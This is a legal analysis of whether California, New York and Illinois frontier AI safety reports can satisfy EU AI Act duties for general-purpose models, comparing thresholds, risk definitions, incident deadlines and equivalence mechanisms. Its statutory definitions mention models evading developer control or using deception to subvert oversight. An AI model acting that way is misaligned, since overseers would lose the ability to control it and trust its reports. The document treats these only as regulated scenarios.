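# Can US frontier AI safety reports count as compliance with the EU AI Act?

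## The two sets of duties and what recognition could mean

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Chapter V regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Many of the companies that train the most capable of these models are American, and since January 2026 a California law has required the largest of them to publish documents about the safety of their models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These companies write about the same model for several governments, so they have an interest in whether a document written for California can also count under the EU Act.

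The answer depends on the wording of the Act, which the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended with effect from 27 July 2026. Much published commentary still describes the older text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording with the changes marked.

### Whom the EU rules bind

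Chapter V binds providers, meaning companies or other bodies that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Under Article 2, it applies to providers based inside or outside the EU. The duties apply once the model is first supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity.

A US developer has no duties under Chapter V for a model it never offers in the EU. If it does offer the model there, it has the same duties as an EU company and must also appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative established in the EU before the launch. The representative checks that the required documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking its obligations, it must end the mandate and tell the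 regulator why.

The Act puts the most capable models in a separate class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision. A provider whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk.

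The US state laws start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. If a developer offers a model that large in Europe, the model will therefore be presumed to be in the EU's top class, and the developer will have both layers of European duties.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and contains four main duties. The provider must draw up technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it to the regulator on request. It must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the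 training content, using an official template. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
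- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including risks that stem from the model's development or use;
- to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

Of Article 55's four duties, only the incident duty is mainly a duty to report something. The other three require conduct, such as testing the model and securing the servers. A document, European or American, can help to prove that a company did this work, but it can't replace the work. For these three duties, a US report could therefore "satisfy" Article 55 only as evidence that the company did what the article requires.

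Article 53(4) and Article 55(2) set out, in almost identical words, how a provider may demonstrate compliance. Providers may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, is published. A provider that complies with such a standard is presumed to meet its duties to the extent that the standard covers them. Providers who use neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". These provisions don't change the duties themselves, but a foreign document might help a provider show that it has met them.

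The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, assesses compliance. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, so a US developer has to persuade one regulator rather than twenty-seven national ones. The AI Office can request documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that is insufficient, it can evaluate the model, and the Commission can demand access for this purpose, including to source code. The Commission can then ask for corrective measures or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the duties or giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

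The duties of Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but models that entered the market later have had no grace period. The Digital Omnibus moved the dates for high-risk AI systems, which a different part of the Act covers, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

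### The three US state laws

There is no federal statute, so the American duties come from three states. California moved first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train models above the 10^26 threshold and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

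Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework, a standing document on how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and the risks from its internal use of its models. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its risk assessments on internal use, by default every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These summaries and incident reports are not made public. "Catastrophic risk" covers only a short list of scenarios, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control, in which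 a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, changed after it was signed. According to an alert by the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with one that follows California's closely, often word for word. The new article sets a stricter deadline for incident reports than California's, at 72 hours, and forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on their ownership and contacts.

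Illinois came third with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Its new requirement is an annual audit by an independent third party. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill that the state Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The filings listed for Illinois below are based on that text.

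| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Published documents | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports | Framework, transparency reports, redacted audit report with summary |
| Filed with the state | Internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | The same, plus disclosure statement | The same, plus disclosure statement and redacted audit report |
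| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The term "US frontier safety report" covers the frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports that these laws require. As of December 2026, this means a California document in practice, because the other two laws have not yet taken effect. The differences between the states should not matter much for compliance with the EU AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard.

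California and New York both let a developer publish the transparency information inside a larger document, such as the system card, the long technical report that developers often release with a new model. But under both statutes, these duties add to a developer's duties under other law and do not relieve it of them, so any relief from its EU duties has to come from EU law.

### Four strengths of recognition

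Recognition, in the broad sense, is any legal effect that EU law gives to a document made for another jurisdiction. People who say a US report should "count" in the EU may mean at least four different things, ranging from almost no legal effect to a full substitute for the European duty.

In the weakest form of recognition, the regulator accepts the document as evidence. Suppose the AI Office asks a provider how it tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the provider sends the risk assessment from its California transparency report. The officials read it, decide how much weight it deserves and ask for more if it falls short. The provider still has to show that it complies. This requires no new legal act, and the AI Office seems to have little reason to refuse to read a relevant document because of where it came from. But California allows developers to redact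 published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. If a provider sends only the redacted version, the AI Office might consider its answer incomplete.

In a stronger form of recognition, the company writes one document that meets both laws' requirements and sends it to both authorities, each of which applies its own test. New York's law has a similar provision for incident reports. If a developer reports under federal rules that the state has approved, it must send New York copies of those reports at the same time. A developer could likewise write a single incident report for California and the AI Office, meeting the earlier deadline and covering the longer list of required contents. This would reduce drafting work and the risk of giving regulators inconsistent accounts, but it would not remove any duty. It also has limited use under the EU AI Act, because providers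 must submit incident reports unprompted but provide technical documentation only on request.

A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the Commission. The Act's example is the harmonised standard. If a provider follows a European standard on model evaluation, the Commission must presume that the provider meets the evaluation duty, as far as the standard covers it, unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise. The presumption comes from following the standard, so a US document could help only indirectly, by recording that the company did what the standard requires. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but that wording does not create a presumption.

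Deemed compliance is the strongest effect recognition could have. A developer that complies with one law is treated in law as complying with the other, and the second regulator no longer applies its own requirements. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would do this in the opposite direction, by accepting a commitment to EU requirements as meeting a condition of state law. The bill is separate from the law that Illinois enacted. As introduced in February 2026, it would shield developers from liability for certain critical harms if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It would deem a developer to have met the publication condition if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes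 of practice. A US report would get the same treatment in Europe only if EU law contained a corresponding clause for US requirements.

The enacted state laws use the same mechanism, but only for federal rules. Under the California text that GovBuddy reproduces, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal rule is deemed to comply with the state's reporting section to the extent that it follows that rule, and a breach of the federal rule becomes a breach of California law. If the federal rule stops meeting the test, the office must revoke the designation. This kind of deemed compliance requires someone with the legal power to compare two sets of rules and act on the result.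 Whether anyone in Brussels has that power over American rules depends on the text of the AI Act, not on the quality of the American documents.

For a developer, these four effects differ greatly in practice. Using a US report as evidence might save it some drafting, while deemed compliance would let it follow California's rules in place of Europe's. Each legal route for a US report, from "alternative adequate means" to an amendment of the Act, therefore has to be judged by the strongest effect it can produce.

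## How much of the EU duties a US safety report covers

A US report can help only with the EU duties that its contents are relevant to, whatever legal effect EU law might give it. Articles 53 and 55 together contain eight duties. The table compares each with what California requires a large developer to write down, following the enacted text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and notes where New York and Illinois differ. The Illinois entries follow the bill that the state Senate passed. "Partly covered" means that the US documents would give the AI Office some, but not all, of the facts it needs to judge compliance.

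| EU duty | What California's documents contain | New York and Illinois | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Art. 53) | Release date, languages, output types, intended uses, restrictions on use, summaries of risk assessments | Illinois: summaries must be machine-readable | Partly covered |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Art. 53) | Nothing written for them | Same | Missing |
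| Copyright policy (Art. 53) | Nothing | Same | Missing |
| Public summary of training content (Art. 53) | Nothing | Same | Missing |
| State-of-the-art model evaluation (Art. 55) | The developer's own thresholds, summaries of its assessments and their results | New York: framework must go into detail. Illinois: yearly outside audit from 2028 | Partly covered |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks (Art. 55) | Assessments and mitigations for catastrophic risks only | Same | Partly covered |
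| Reporting serious incidents (Art. 55) | Reports on four kinds of incident, usually within 15 days | Same incidents, 72 hours | Partly covered |
| Cybersecurity of model and infrastructure (Art. 55) | How the developer secures unreleased model weights | Same | Partly covered |

### Which models and companies owe a report

A developer comes under California's law once it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because the EU's presumption begins at 10^25, a developer can have all of the Article 55 duties for a model that no US state law covers. It would then have no statutory US report to offer the AI Office, though it might have published a system card voluntarily.

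*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the most detailed published comparison of the regimes and covers developments up to June 2026. It puts the threshold for the EU's basic duties lower still, at 10^23 operations. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, it counts three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's top class would contain about six times as many models as the American one.

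That count probably misses some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It includes none from Anthropic, although CSIS itself describes how Anthropic's Mythos, released to a restricted group in April 2026, alarmed the White House by finding thousands of software vulnerabilities. Outsiders can estimate training compute for only some models. Still, some models are almost certainly subject to the EU duties but not the US ones.

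Another gap arises because California's full set of duties applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company with a model above 10^26 must still report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report, but that report needs only seven items, none of which concerns safety testing: the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Chapter V of the EU Act has no revenue threshold, so the company would have the same four duties under Article 55 as its largest competitors, and its US report would cover very little of them.

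New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which should make little difference for a model on general sale.

### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

California's framework and transparency report deal with "catastrophic risk". To count, a risk must be of a single incident that passes the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and that involves one of three kinds of behaviour:

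- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

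The EU Act defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risks must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or damage. According to CSIS, the current US bills all cover weapons, serious crime and cyberattacks, and most also cover loss of control, while the EU's Code of Practice adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

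Suppose a developer finds that its model is very good at writing personalised political propaganda. In the EU, this could be a systemic risk that the developer would have to assess and decide how to address. California law doesn't count it as a catastrophic risk, so the developer could leave it out of its framework and transparency report. The same goes for harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents, because California counts only harm from a single incident.

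Even on cyberattacks, where the two regimes seem to agree, California's definition covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It leaves out attacks by a criminal gang that uses a model as a skilled assistant and directs it throughout. For weapons, by contrast, the statute expressly covers help to humans. A developer that assessed only what California requires could therefore produce good evidence on biological weapons but have a gap in its evidence on cybercrime directed by humans.

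The death and damage figures probably affect a developer's tests less than the conclusions it draws from them. A test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is the same whether the law's threshold is 50 deaths or none. But a developer could find that its model might contribute to an attack that kills 20 people and still correctly report that it found no catastrophic risk.

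California's reports go further than the EU's rules in one respect, because they cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. The EU duties begin only when the developer puts a model on the EU market. A summary of these internal risks might contain useful evidence about loss of control, but it may concern a model that is not on the EU market, in which case the AI Office would have no duties to enforce for that model.

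### Testing and mitigation: describing them or having to do them

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, but the statute does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities or specify which tests to run and which mitigations are good enough. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law lets frontier companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this as a starting point, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

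California's law requires more than disclosure, because a developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law. If a developer commits in its framework to a biological-weapons evaluation before each release, California can penalise it for skipping one. But the developer wrote that commitment and can change it, and only has to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

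Unlike SB 53, Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation. That phrase is broad, but it gives the AI Office a standard that the company did not choose. A developer that ran an outdated test and described it accurately in California could comply fully with SB 53, but the same description sent to the AI Office would be evidence that the developer had breached Article 55.

The rules on outside testing differ in a similar way. California's transparency report must state how far third-party evaluators took part, but a company can lawfully report that none did. The Code of Practice, as CSIS describes it, commits its signatories to third-party evaluations unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts. The Act itself does not require these evaluations.

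New York's wording is slightly stronger than California's. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's text uses only "approaches". Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit. Under the bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, any material deviations and the company's internal controls. This would be better evidence for the AI Office than the company's own account. However, the auditor checks whether the company followed the Illinois statute and its own framework, not whether its tests were state of the art.

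California may move closer to the European approach. On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight and an emergency power to shut systems down, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If the legislature adopts such standards, a California report could record compliance with the state's standards instead of the company's own.

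### Who reads the documents, and when

California's two main documents are public, but the developer may redact them to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The incident reports and internal-use summaries go only to the state and are exempt from public-records requests.

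In the EU, providers prepare most of this material for the AI Office rather than the public. They keep their technical documentation ready in case the AI Office requests it, and the Act does not require them to publish their risk assessments. Companies that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter also send the AI Office a Model Report on a model's systemic risks before putting the model on the market.

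The US report is written for the public, while the EU documentation is for a regulator that expects to see everything relevant. The details a developer is most likely to redact, such as exactly how it tested for biological-weapons capability and where its safeguards failed, are also details the AI Office would need. The developer could send the unredacted version instead, but it would have to keep that version for the EU's ten-year retention period. A developer that deleted it after California's five years might have only the redacted version when the AI Office asked.

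The timing at launch fits fairly well. California requires the transparency report before or when the developer makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to third parties, wherever they are. So a model that reaches European customers should already have its California report, unless it falls below the US thresholds. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

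US safety reports match the EU duties less closely after a model is launched. The EU provider must keep its documentation up to date, while a California transparency report describes the model at release, and the developer does not have to publish a new one until it substantially modifies the model. The developer must review its framework at least once a year, but the framework sets out the company's general approach and would not necessarily record what the company has learned about a particular model since launch.

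### Incidents and deadlines

California, New York and Illinois list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its behaviour.

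The EU's list of serious incidents is longer, according to CSIS. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, as well as deaths and serious harm to people, property or the environment. The EU sets no minimum number of victims.

The deadlines differ as well. Article 55 itself requires only that the provider report "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into four periods, which depend on the harm:

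- two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure;
- five days if it is a serious breach of cybersecurity;
- ten days if someone dies;
- fifteen days if it harms people's health or fundamental rights, property or the environment.

California usually requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the agency that receives ordinary reports.

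Suppose a model causes a blackout with $200 million of damage and no injuries. A Code signatory would have two days to tell the AI Office. California would probably not require a report, because the damage is under $1 billion. If the damage were $2 billion and the model had caused it through an unsupervised cyberattack, California would require a report, but a company that took the full 15 days allowed would miss the Code's deadline by 13 days. New York's 72-hour deadline is also one day longer than the Code's.

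California's definition also doesn't cover the theft of a model's weights if nobody gets hurt. Under the Code, the theft could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a five-day reporting deadline. Conversely, if a model deceives its own developer but has so far harmed nobody, that can be a critical safety incident in California but has no obvious place on the EU list.

The contents of the two reports also differ. California's reporting form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. The EU also requires developers to report possible corrective measures, so they would have to add these to the information they gave California.

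Two of the published comparisons do not help much here because they use the wrong EU rule. *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, notes a close resemblance in the 15-day deadline, but takes that deadline from the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules apply to systems used in areas such as hiring or medical devices, and their incident reports go to national authorities. Fine makes the same comparison in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. CSIS uses the Code, but concludes that developers have longer to report in the EU than under most US bills. This is wrong for California, since none of the Code's four periods is longer than California's 15 days. CSIS also gives 15 days as the usual period in Illinois, but the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety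 and transparency standards* (2026) gives 72 hours for the law as signed, which matches the bill text.

### Cybersecurity and penalties

The California framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. Article 55 requires adequate protection for the model as a whole and for its physical infrastructure, such as the data centres that hold it. A framework that described only the weights would leave the AI Office without much of the information about these wider protections. A description of security practices is also weak evidence, because it records what a company says it does, and the public version will leave out much of the detail for good reason.

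The penalties differ widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or failing to follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. Fine points out that the statute does not address enforcement against developers below the revenue threshold. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. Illinois also makes it a violation not to have an audit.

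The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. Fine also gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for misleading answers to authorities, but that applies to other parts of the Act. For general-purpose models, the 3% maximum covers misleading answers too. A developer that relies too much on its California report to comply with the EU Act is therefore taking a much larger risk than it took when it wrote the report.

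The US penalties make the reports somewhat more credible. All three states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The AI Office could fairly give more weight to a document written under that rule than to an ordinary blog post.

### The EU duties with no US counterpart

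Three of the four duties in Article 53 have no equivalent in the frontier safety laws.

Copyright is the clearest gap, because nothing in SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois bill concerns it. Even an excellent safety framework could omit whether the company's web crawler respects rightsholders' opt-outs.

The public summary of training content is also missing. California's transparency report need not mention training data. A separate California law already requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post documentation about the data they used for training, according to the legislative summary at the head of SB 53. A developer could draw on that documentation to fill in the EU's official template, but it isn't a safety report, and California did not write its requirements with the EU template in mind.

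The third gap is information for companies that build the model into their own products. If a European company adds a US model to its customer-service software, a California transparency report would give it only the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. That would fill a few lines of the documentation the EU requires, which is too little to call the duty partly covered. Developers often publish technical guides for business customers, but for commercial reasons, not because of SB 53.

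The remaining Article 53 duty, technical documentation for the AI Office, does overlap with the US reports. The same few product facts and the summaries of risk assessments would be useful here. But the Act also requires information on the model's architecture, its training methods and data, the computing power used and the energy consumed. US law does not require developers to report any of this, although the 10^26 threshold means they must know roughly how much compute they used.

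### How close the published comparisons put the regimes

CSIS finds that US and EU rules govern frontier models in the same way, through a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation, but that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm. Freshfields also finds similar requirements for risk management, documentation and incident reporting, but a narrower scope in California. Fine, by contrast, argues that the regimes have little in common beyond both being governance frameworks.

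This disagreement arises partly because Fine and CSIS compare SB 53 with different EU texts. Fine mostly uses the rules for high-risk systems, which require data-quality measures and a conformity assessment before a product goes on sale. Those rules regulate a different kind of product, so it is unsurprising that California has nothing similar, and the comparison has little bearing on Chapter V. CSIS finds more agreement because it compares SB 53 with the Code's Safety and Security chapter, its closest European counterpart.

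CSIS overstates how much of a developer's EU duties a US report would cover. It lists only two baseline duties for all general-purpose models, technical documentation and a copyright policy. It omits the training-content summary and the information for downstream companies, and the US reports contain neither. The agreement CSIS describes does exist, but it concerns Article 55.

CSIS plausibly attributes that agreement to the many people and companies that worked on both sets of rules. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice chair of the Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the California report on frontier AI policy that preceded SB 53. CSIS also cites a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which compared companies' published safety frameworks with the Code's measures and found a great deal of alignment. If that finding is right, the documents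 the largest developers publish may cover more of Article 55 than SB 53 requires.

Freshfields advises companies that already comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models that they will be "well-positioned" for SB 53. It does not suggest that companies complying with SB 53 are well positioned for the EU rules. This is consistent with the EU duties being broader.

### The count

For a large developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the US reports partly cover five of the eight EU duties and miss the other three. The five are all four duties under Article 55 and the technical documentation duty under Article 53. Coverage is much lower for a smaller developer, whose transparency report would contribute little beyond basic facts about the product.

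The five partly covered duties differ in how close they are to being met. Risk assessment is probably the closest, at least for biological weapons and loss of control, where a developer could send the AI Office its full, unredacted assessment and add the risks that California leaves out. Whether a report meets the evaluation duty depends on the quality of its tests. Incident reports need a wider definition of an incident and an earlier deadline, but a company can adopt both in its internal procedures fairly easily. Cybersecurity is the furthest from being met, because a published description can provide so little of the proof. The copyright policy, the training-content summary and the downstream documentation would need separate work under any legal route.

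## Why the Commission cannot simply declare US rules equivalent

Even a US report that covered all eight duties would not relieve a developer of them unless EU law gave the report that effect. The EU usually does this through an equivalence decision, in which the Commission formally declares a foreign country's rules as good as the EU's, so that compliance with them counts in the EU. The Commission has already done this for some American rules. One decision, dated 13 October 2017, covers derivatives, which are financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. It accepts the US arrangements for derivatives supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission as equivalent to certain EU requirements (European Commission, 2023).

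The Commission could adopt that decision because Article 13(2) of the EU's regulation on derivatives empowers it to. The AI Act has no such clause for general-purpose models, and the Commission cannot add one itself.

### The data-protection clause: GDPR Article 45

The best-known clause of this kind is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the transfer of personal data out of the EU. GDPR.eu's *Art. 45 GDPR Transfers on the basis of an adequacy decision* reproduces the clause, which allows the Commission to decide that a foreign country ensures an adequate level of protection. Companies can then send personal data there without specific authorisation. This "adequacy decision" is unrelated to the adequacy assessment that the Commission publishes for a code of practice under the AI Act.

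The Commission must first examine the country's respect for the rule of law, its legislation (including the rules on government access to data), its international commitments, and whether it has an independent regulator with adequate enforcement powers. The decision is an implementing act, a type of Commission legislation that sets uniform conditions for applying a law. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft and can block it. The decision can cover a whole country, one of its territories or a single sector. A similar option would matter for frontier AI, because the American duties come from individual states.

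The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the standard for "adequate" protection in its 2015 *Schrems* judgment. The foreign country's protection need not be identical to the EU's, but it must be "essentially equivalent". The Court repeated this test in a second *Schrems* judgment in 2020. It added that before adopting an adequacy decision, the Commission must find, with reasons, that the country in fact ensures such protection through its domestic law or international commitments.

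Both judgments struck down Commission decisions about the United States. The first ended Safe Harbour, and the second, as Saluste (2021) notes, invalidated its successor, the Privacy Shield. The Commission had an express power to make these decisions and had spent years negotiating, but neither decision survived in court.

The Commission can also end an adequacy decision itself. It must monitor the foreign country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, it must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary. The change is not retroactive, so it does not make earlier transfers unlawful.

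A GDPR adequacy decision removes an obstacle to sending data abroad, but a US company that offers services to people in the EU must still comply with the GDPR itself. The "adequacy decision for AI" that some people want would not let a developer sell a model in Europe under California's rules if it worked the same way. That would require a stronger clause, and the closest example is in financial law.

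### The financial clause: MiFIR Article 47

The Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR) lets some foreign investment firms serve EU clients under their home country's rules. According to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, the Commission may adopt an equivalence decision if the foreign country meets three conditions:

- its firms must comply with legally binding requirements that have "equivalent effect" to the EU's;
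- its authorities must supervise the firms and enforce those requirements effectively;
- its law must have an effective equivalent system for recognising foreign firms.

If the foreign firms' business in the EU is likely to be of systemic importance, the Commission must make a "detailed and granular assessment" before it finds the requirements equivalent.

Even after an equivalence decision, each foreign firm must apply to register with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU regulator. Before any firm can register, ESMA and the foreign regulator must agree on how they will share information, report breaches and coordinate inspections. ESMA then checks that the firm is authorised and effectively supervised at home, and has up to 180 working days from a complete application to decide. A registered firm can serve professional clients and large financial counterparties throughout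 the EU without opening a branch, and member states cannot add requirements in the areas that EU law covers.

This comes close to deemed compliance, but the firm must still report to ESMA every year on its EU business, keep its records of EU orders and transactions available for five years, and tell clients that it is not supervised in the EU.

The Commission can withdraw the equivalence decision for the whole country, and every firm from that country then loses the right to operate under it. ESMA can also act against a single firm, for example by suspending one that refuses to cooperate with an inspection. ESMA sends the Commission a confidential report each year on how the foreign country's rules and enforcement are changing, to inform these choices.

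A country is not entitled to an equivalence decision just because its rules are similar to the EU's. In July 2019 the European Commission described equivalence as a unilateral measure that lets foreign firms comply with "only one set of rules". According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Commission sets out its equivalence policy with non-EU countries* (2019), the Commission regards the process as primarily risk management and the decisions as discretionary. In July 2020, for example, the Commission announced that it would not decide on British investment firms under Article 47 in the short to medium term (White & Case, 2021), although the UK was still applying EU financial law during its post-Brexit transition.

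California would have trouble meeting MiFIR's conditions if they applied to AI. SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so the Commission could hardly find its effect equivalent to the EU duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations. The condition on recognising foreign firms would be a problem too, because SB 53 has no provision for accepting European rules. A narrower decision might be easier to justify. The 2017 derivatives decision covered only certain requirements, and an AI decision could cover only incident reporting, once California's deadlines and list of incidents were closer to the EU's.

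### California's clause for federal incident rules

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, does have a clause for accepting another government's rules, but only those of the US federal government. A developer can meet the state's incident-reporting duties by following a federal text that the Office of Emergency Services has designated, by regulation, as at least substantially equivalent. The text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require anyone to report to California. A developer that has opted for the federal text can later return to California's own reporting rules.

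The clause covers only one part of the statute. A developer using it would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and send the state its summaries of risks from internal use. The clause would not let it follow the EU's Code of Practice instead, however strict the Code's deadlines are.

SB 53's clause is more generous than MiFIR in one respect, since a federal guidance document can qualify even if it is not binding. But California gives up less control. Under MiFIR, the EU relies mainly on the foreign regulator to supervise the firm, whereas a developer that breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53, so California can act without waiting for the federal government. If the EU ever wanted to accept American incident rules, this design would probably suit it better than MiFIR's, because the AI Office would not have to depend on California's attorney general to make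 a developer report incidents.

### Why the Commission needs an express power

Chapter V of the AI Act (Articles 51 to 56) does not assign anyone the task of comparing foreign rules with the EU's. The closest provision is Article 56, which requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages the drafting of codes of practice. This affects what goes into a European code but does not give legal effect to a Californian statute.

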